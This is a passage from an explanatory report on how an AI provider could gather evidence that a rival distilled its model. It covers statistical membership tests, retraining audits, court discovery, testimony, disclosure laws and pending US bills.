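$$\text{gain}(x)=\operatorname*{average}_{c}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{before}}\,\|\,\pi_T)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{after}}\,\|\,\pi_T)\right]$$

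$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A positive gain means training moved the student towards the teacher on this prompt. The gain should usually be larger for prompts used in training, though related prompts will also show some gain.

The table shows how much adding each kind of information improved detection for a Qwen student trained on maths problems. The detection rates use a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of unused prompts.

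| Information used | Ranking accuracy (AUC) | Training prompts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the student's confidence | 0.727 | 1.6% |
| Plus the size of the change in its predictions | 0.772 | 4.4% |
| Plus movement towards the teacher | 0.879 | 18.6% |
| Plus change in uncertainty relative to the teacher | 0.894 | 24.4% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The full method scored between 0.791 and 0.941 on maths across three model families, but detected only 11% to 24% of training prompts at the strict threshold when the auditor could see all of the teacher's probabilities. That threshold is also less certain than it looks because, with 1,000 unused prompts, a 0.1% false-alarm rate is a single false alarm.

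The test conditions were also favourable. The students were trained on the same 1,000 prompts ten times, and the auditor had a set of prompts known to be in the training data. In a real case, that set would have to come from Birch. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy falls when training on one prompt also improves the student on similar ones, which is what developers want.

The test is meant to detect whether a prompt was used, not to identify the teacher. It still worked fairly well for two of the families when the researchers substituted a related model for the real teacher. This helps an auditor who lacks the teacher, but it also means a positive result may not distinguish the teacher from related models. Neither company could run the test alone, because Birch has the two versions of the student and Alder has the teacher's full probabilities.

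### Retraining without the disputed data

An auditor who has the last checkpoint from before Alder's answers entered the training could also measure how much those answers changed Birch's model. The auditor would repeat the remaining stages with and without the answers and compare the results. This takes far less compute than training two models from scratch, and if Birch used the answers only in fine-tuning, it could take a small fraction of the compute used in the original training. Banaei and colleagues' experiment with OLMo 2 shows that researchers can repeat a large stage of training with controlled changes when the developer supplies the materials.

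The result depends on what replaces the removed data. Suppose Birch-2 scores 80 on a maths test, 74 if the auditor deletes Alder's answers, and 78 if the auditor replaces them with solutions from an open model that Birch could lawfully have used. Alder's answers added six points compared with no replacement, but two compared with the open model's solutions. A court assessing what Birch gained would probably care more about the two-point gain, but the parties would argue over which substitute was realistic.

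The auditor must also remove near-copies and paraphrases, or the "clean" model will still learn from Alder. Each version needs several runs because scores vary by chance. If a later stage used reinforcement learning, the auditor must repeat that stage too, because a different starting model will produce different attempts. If Alder's model acted as a judge, the auditor would also need to replace the judge and repeat the training it guided.

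### Court orders, testimony and whistleblowers

*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) notes that a data owner cannot compel a malicious developer to supply cryptographic proofs. A court, however, can order a company within its jurisdiction to produce documents. In the United States, this happens through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must give the other relevant evidence. Alder can't demand Birch's files on suspicion alone, because its complaint must state enough facts to make the claim plausible. Account records or a statistical match could meet that standard, even if they would not win the case.

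Copyright cases against AI companies show how courts handle records of this size. In May 2025, a federal court in New York issued a preservation order in a case over training on The New York Times' articles, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that OpenAI considered 99.99% of them irrelevant and warned of the risk to users' privacy. The judge noted that OpenAI would remove identifying details and that only the other side's lawyers could see the data. OpenAI (2025) was still objecting in December, after the judge extended the order to a second group of plaintiffs.

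A protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* is closer to what a distillation case would need. Under it, OpenAI must try to anonymize two samples of conversation data, each with five million rows, before running keyword searches on them. A court could order a similar procedure that uses text matching instead of keywords. But discovery would also entitle Birch to test Alder's account of its own logs, and a provider may prefer not to sue if suing would expose its customers' conversations and its detection methods.

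If a company in a US civil case deletes electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

Sworn testimony can sometimes provide evidence that no outside test can. On April 30, 2026, in the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) and a German Press Agency report in The Sun Daily, *Musk admits OpenAI used to train xAI models* (2026). The admission is strong evidence because Musk runs xAI and had no obvious reason to make it falsely. But the reported answer does not identify which xAI model was the student, how much data it trained on, how xAI got the outputs, or whether Musk was also counting models used only as judges. Settling those points would require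 dataset files and logs.

An employee could reveal the same facts without a lawsuit, and might know which files to look for. A leaked script or dataset list can be selective or fake, so an investigator should check it against evidence the source could not easily have invented, such as prompts that match Alder's unpublished logs. US law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. A breach of a provider's terms may not count as a violation of law, so a potential whistleblower can't be sure of this protection.

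### Disclosure laws and regulators

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data that specifically mentions distillation. There, the company must state whether it created such data, or had someone create it, to train the model. If so, it must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data. If a developer collected answers from Claude or GPT-5 for training, an honest summary should therefore name that model.

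The duty has gaps. If Birch bought Alder's answers from a broker, it might list them as a private dataset from a third party, without mentioning Alder. If the answers came from a public dataset, Birch might list only the dataset's name. A teacher model that only graded answers may not fit the section. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, including the original DeepSeek-V3 and R1.

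California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is weaker on this point because it does not expressly require developers to name the model that produced their synthetic data. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, and state whether they used synthetic data generation. They may also explain why they needed synthetic data. Listing a dataset's owner might not identify the model either, since OpenAI and Anthropic assign ownership of outputs to the customer.

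Regulators can request records that the public cannot see. The European Commission can request a model's technical documentation and fine a company that supplies false information. If the documentation omits a teacher model, an employee could report this through the EU AI Office's confidential whistleblower channel. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and congressional committees can demand documents, but, like courts, they have difficulty obtaining them when the company and its servers are in China.

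### How much proof is enough

| Action | Standard of proof | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Claim for breach of contract | More likely than not | Showing that Birch accepted the terms and was behind the accounts |
| Criminal prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt | Tying the acts and intent to particular people |
| US export restrictions | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | Choosing the right company |

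The calculation for SCOUT raised a 20% suspicion to about 62%, which is nominally above the standard for a contract claim. A judge would still have to decide whether to admit the test. US federal courts consider a method's known error rate, among other factors, and SCOUT's error rate is very uncertain after the 19 trials. If Birch bought the answers from a broker, it may never have agreed to Alder's terms. Alder would probably need evidence of effect or of its own losses to win substantial damages.

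In a criminal case, 62% would be far too low. Prosecutors would also have to choose an offence. Trade-secret charges are legally uncertain, according to Just Security, because it is unsettled whether outputs a company serves to its customers can be trade secrets. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says it is also hard to prove a link between the outputs and a rival's abilities. Just Security suggests that unauthorized-access charges may fit better because of the false credentials. Those charges would depend on who used the accounts and how, so prosecutors might not need any training records.

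Export restrictions require the least proof, and the government can impose them without Birch's cooperation, even if no training records are disclosed. That makes them the most practical response to a foreign company, but also the most likely to punish the wrong company.

### Records held abroad and pending bills

A US court can order a Chinese developer to produce its files if it has jurisdiction over the company, but Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. The Hague Evidence Convention allows requests through the Chinese authorities, but for pretrial discovery China accepts only those that list specific documents directly connected to the case. Alder would therefore have to know what Birch's dataset was called before asking for it. If Birch ignored the lawsuit, Alder might win by default, which would settle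 its legal claim without establishing how Birch trained its model.

Some records may be outside China. Just Security reports that Chinese companies have trained on rented servers in other countries and carried training data to computing clusters in Southeast Asia. A court that can't reach the developer may still be able to reach the hosts of those servers, who may have bills, access logs or stored files. A developer confident in its records could also let a neutral examiner inspect them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to limit how much data the developer exposes. The developer gives the examiner only hashes, then opens the full data on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that cannot communicate with the outside world.

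Two US bills address distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use export controls and sanctions. Huxiu reported in July 2026 that the House had passed it, and Hansen was still urging its passage in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on the bipartisan AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

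As these reports describe them, neither bill would give investigators new access to a developer's training data. But the second would require the institute to define "distillation attack". If the definition covers bulk collection of outputs through false accounts, a provider's logs could be enough to show an attack. If it requires that someone trained a model on the outputs, accusers would again need records that only the developer has.
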